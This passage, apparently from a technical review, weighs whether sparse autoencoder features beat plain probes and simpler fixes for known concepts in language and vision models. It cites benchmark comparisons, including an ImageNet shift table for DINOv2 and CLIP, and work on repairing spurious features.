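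With plentiful data, the selection picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAE probes available slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results with few examples or unbalanced classes. Plain logistic regression did better when some labels were wrong and generalised better on eight tasks with shifted test data, such as prompts in another language. Readable features did help explain some failures. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the eight selected features included one for scientific equipment, and keeping only the most relevant feature improved the score on shifted data.

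Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept these results but limit their scope in *Position*, which first appeared as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If an engineer can already name the concept, labelled examples or a prompt will usually find or change it more directly. An SAE reconstruction also contains less information than the original vector, which puts any probe built on it at a disadvantage. SAEs are more useful for finding out which concepts matter, such as which properties of a headline predict clicks, because they supply candidates without anyone having to list them first.

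The later title drops the "not to act" half, and Peng and colleagues now acknowledge increasingly positive results on known concepts, citing work by Cywiński and Deja and by Arad and colleagues. They add that SAEs look better when the resources each method needs are taken into account. The disagreement has therefore narrowed to how often SAEs beat a good baseline on known concepts, and how many resources they need to do so.

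The argument about lost information carries over to vision, since it holds for any imperfect reconstruction. The success of prompting carries over less well, because an ordinary image classifier cannot follow instructions. The closest vision experiment comes from Olson and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either plain image vectors or SAE features, and tested them on four shifted sets:

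| Accuracy | DINOv2, plain | DINOv2, SAE | CLIP, plain | CLIP, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2% | 83.8% | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 75.0% | 75.5% | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 62.2% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 53.8% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 58.2% | 61.8% | 42.1% | 39.6% |
| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | 75.2% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 55.8% |

Olson and colleagues describe the SAE features as better under shift, but averaged over the four shifted sets, the features scored 0.9 points lower with DINOv2 and 0.4 lower with CLIP. They did better in five of the eight shifted comparisons, but a loss of almost nine points on art and cartoons with DINOv2 outweighed those gains. With a ResNet, they did worse on every set. The researchers also say that more tuning might have improved the plain classifiers.

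These vision results are more mixed than the language ones, and they concern classification rather than editing. When Morelli and colleagues used SAE features to guide fine-tuning, a plain L2 penalty came within 0.1 points of this method on the shifted ImageNet sets. So far, acting on known visual concepts through an SAE has shown no consistent advantage over simpler methods either.

An engineer could combine the two approaches by using a dictionary to find that forests cause the errors, then labeling the backgrounds of a few hundred held-out pictures and retraining the last layer on a balanced selection. Comparing this repair with deleting the "forest" feature would show whether the dictionary is needed for the repair as well as the diagnosis.

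### Which models, and does a repair last?

Most direct edits have been made to CLIP models. Researchers have removed heads and channels from ViT-B/16, L/14 and H/14, edited SAE features in ViT-B/32, and suppressed heads that respond to text in images in models up to ViT-bigG/14. Results often change with model size, so success on one model is weak evidence that a method will work on another. Researchers have more often diagnosed vision transformers without a text encoder than repaired them. Exceptions include removing spurious features from an ImageNet ViT and fine-tuning ViT-B and DINOv2 with concept masks. Retraining with human feedback on concepts has mostly involved convolutional networks.

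All of these experiments use fixed image datasets to score models, and none follows a repaired model in daily use. Some are closer to practice than Waterbirds is. Choi and colleagues adapted classifiers to slides from a different hospital. Kang and colleagues applied their token-removal test to classifying breast masses, though to find spurious signals rather than repair them.

In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, last-layer retraining improved an early-stopped GroupDRO network on only one dataset, a collection of satellite images. The training images dated from before 2016, while the held-out and test images came from 2016 and 2017. The researchers attribute the gain to the held-out images coming from the same later period as the test images. An engineer repairing a deployed model doesn't have this advantage, because they have to choose the repair before next year's images exist.
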